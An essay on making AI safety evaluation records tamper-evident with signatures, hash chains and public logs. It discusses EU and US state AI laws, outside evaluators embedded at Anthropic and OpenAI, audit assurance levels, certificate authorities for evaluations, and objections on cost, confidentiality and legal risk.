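The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Under the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, companies keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. They also agree to protect it from "unintended alterations", but the Code doesn't specify signatures or hash chains. The wording seems better suited to preventing accidental changes than to detecting a company's deliberate edits to its own files.

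California's SB 53 works mainly through public disclosure. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that certain developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, so a timestamped record could help establish when the deadline started. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law doesn't require a digest that would let a regulator check it for changes.

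Much of this disclosure describes procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and is also meant to meet the EU Code. A regulator investigating a particular release would also need its test records.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Tamper-evident records would help with both, but neither law appears to require them. Developers should check the final texts and any later regulations before choosing a record format.

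California adopted two more laws in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes AB 1405, which from January 2029 will prohibit unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI laws. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and include a signed, dated compliance statement.

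The clearest signature requirement in these laws applies to the auditor's statement, not to each test result. Mondaq mentions no requirement for a digital signature or an outside timestamp. The ten-year rule may help more, because an investigator can compare the developer's copy with the auditor's, which the developer doesn't control.

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations, which developers can choose to hire. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state must allow earlier audits to count towards similar requirements where possible, so an auditor may need to confirm that an old report is genuine and that nobody has since corrected it.

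Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to speed up both laws. Mondaq gives two deadlines for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies. Two of those companies had already promised to do this voluntarily.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with that of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four.

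| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | METR has office space at the company | Substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved must involve OpenAI |
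| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

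OpenAI's other arrangements are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist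 yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The critics seem right about the pledge. An employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues would not have normal access. Anthropic has come closer, though so far only with METR.

An evaluator who can search a company's servers may find a failed run that nobody entered in the record, which a hash chain cannot reveal. Exclusions from this access matter because a developer could in principle commission an awkward test through its lawyers and then claim that the result is privileged.

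A signed history could make redactions easier to check. Before negotiating redactions with the company, the evaluator could publish a salted commitment to each paragraph of its report. If the company then removed two of 40 paragraphs, readers could see where the gaps were. A regulator with the full report could confirm that nobody had rewritten the hidden paragraphs, but would still have to judge whether the company had a good reason to hide them.

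Cryptography would help less with the rule on what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But the terms that Mowshowitz quotes prevent Apollo from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI signed each attestation, it couldn't later deny having made it. If OpenAI refused to attest and Apollo couldn't establish the information independently, Apollo could report only the refusal.

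### What auditors need as evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should inspect the whole company as well as its models. They say auditors may need evidence such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. A history of test results covers only a small part of this evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out materially significant deception. The researchers recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the top two feasible yet. Signing and chaining its own results would not by itself move a developer to a higher level, because the auditor would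 still be relying on the developer's account.

Signed records could do more for another of their proposals. They point out that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Each finding should therefore list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when one of them no longer does. An evaluation record could include these conditions as a field:

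```
"valid_while": {"model":         "sha256:91be...",
                "system_prompt": "sha256:e8f3...",
                "safety_filter": "on"}
```

If the developer publishes a signed manifest of its live service every day, the hospital's software can compare the manifest with the evaluation record and warn when the system prompt changes. The software won't detect a change that the developer leaves out of the manifest.

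### Certificates for evaluations

Paul Bricman of Straumli AI has proposed "neural certificate authorities", organisations that issue tamper-evident certificates containing evaluation results. Other authorities could build on these certificates automatically. For example, one authority might certify that a model refuses requests for help with weapons, and another that its safety filter is working. A third could check both signatures and certify that the model meets a hospital's policy, without repeating either test.

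An authority that relies on earlier certificates can avoid a lot of duplicated work, but errors accumulate. If it relies on two certificates, and each has a 90% chance of being right independently of the other, the chance that both are right is only 81%. The authority should therefore list the digests of the certificates it relied on. If an evaluator withdraws one of them, software can then find every certificate that depends on it.

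These authorities would also have a harder job than those that issue website certificates, which can ask an applicant to prove control of a domain by changing something on it. An evaluation authority has to decide whether a test supports a claim about a model's behaviour, and competent authorities could reasonably disagree.

### Who could refuse an unlogged result?

Website certificates also show how logging might spread. DigiCert became the first certificate authority to adopt Certificate Transparency in September 2013, while logging was still voluntary. In 2015, Google's Chrome browser began requiring it for new Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Google then found that Symantec's certificate business had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and from June 2016 Chrome required logging for all new Symantec certificates. Chrome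 extended the rule to every authority in April 2018. Apple has its own requirement, and the desktop version of Firefox added one in February 2025.

Certificate authorities had little choice but to log their certificates once major browsers refused unlogged ones, because website owners would not want a certificate that produced a warning. The browsers could check for logging automatically, and visitors didn't have to understand it.

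AI evaluations have no equivalent of Chrome, which rejects website certificates that are not publicly logged. A single hospital could refuse an unlogged evaluation result, but a large developer might sell to someone else. A public health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals would have more influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. Such rules could also require logged results.

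Insurers could make logging evaluations a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI risks, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to government to be explicitly covered for those risks. Such a requirement would give insurers more influence over developers, though insurers may not yet know whether models with logged tests cause fewer losses.

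Model marketplaces are closer to browsers, since their software could reject any safety claim that lacks a valid inclusion proof before customers see it. Ansari treats cloud providers and marketplaces as potential intermediaries for AI rules. But a marketplace that earns money from a popular model has a reason to keep selling it. California could also include logging in the criteria for its verification organizations, which are due by May 2027.

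All these gatekeepers would need to require registration before the test, or a developer could still log only its best result. Benchmark owners are best placed to enforce this because they control the questions. It seems most plausible to start with large public buyers, perhaps for a few high-risk uses, as Chrome started with one class of certificate.

### Objections

A small evaluator may struggle to afford signed, hash-chained records. Computing is a small part of the cost, but someone has to guard the keys, deal with log failures and renew timestamps for years. The evaluator could start by getting an outside timestamp for each finished report and use a shared log later.

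Developers also worry about confidentiality. NDTV cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Salted commitments let developers make later changes to a record detectable without revealing its contents. Bricman's "hashmarking" protocol lets people create and run a question-and-answer test without sharing the reference answers outright. Outsiders still can't evaluate evidence they aren't allowed to read, so they have to trust the people who have access to it.

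A permanent record of failed tests creates a legal risk because it could help a plaintiff prove that a developer knew about a danger. The developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to test less. However, courts can often demand internal emails and test files anyway, and a prompt, recorded repair may help the defence. The added risk is therefore smaller for a company that fixes its problems than for one that releases the model regardless. Brundage and colleagues suggest targeted legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided it doesn't create a gap in liability. Lawmakers could extend such protection to failures that a developer records and corrects before release, but not to those it ignores.

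A valid signature may also give buyers too much confidence in a poor test. In its comments on SB 813, BSA, a software industry group, argues that the credibility of independent verification depends on the quality of the organisations that do it. It also warns that governments could favour particular benchmarks before the standards are mature. Hash chains don't address either problem. An audit report can reduce buyers' overconfidence by listing the signature checks separately from the auditor's opinion of the test. A signature makes it harder for a careless evaluator to disown a faulty result, so buyers can take the evaluator's past errors into account.

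An ordinary audit contract may be enough for a hospital that chose its evaluator and trusts it. The contract can require the evaluator to keep its files for ten years, let the hospital inspect them, and set damages for any breach. A hash chain adds little in that case. It is more useful when the evaluator has closed, or when the reader never signed the contract, as with a regulator or a later auditor. The reader can then check the records for edits against the chain's anchored head without the evaluator's help. The hospital would still need the contract to claim damages.
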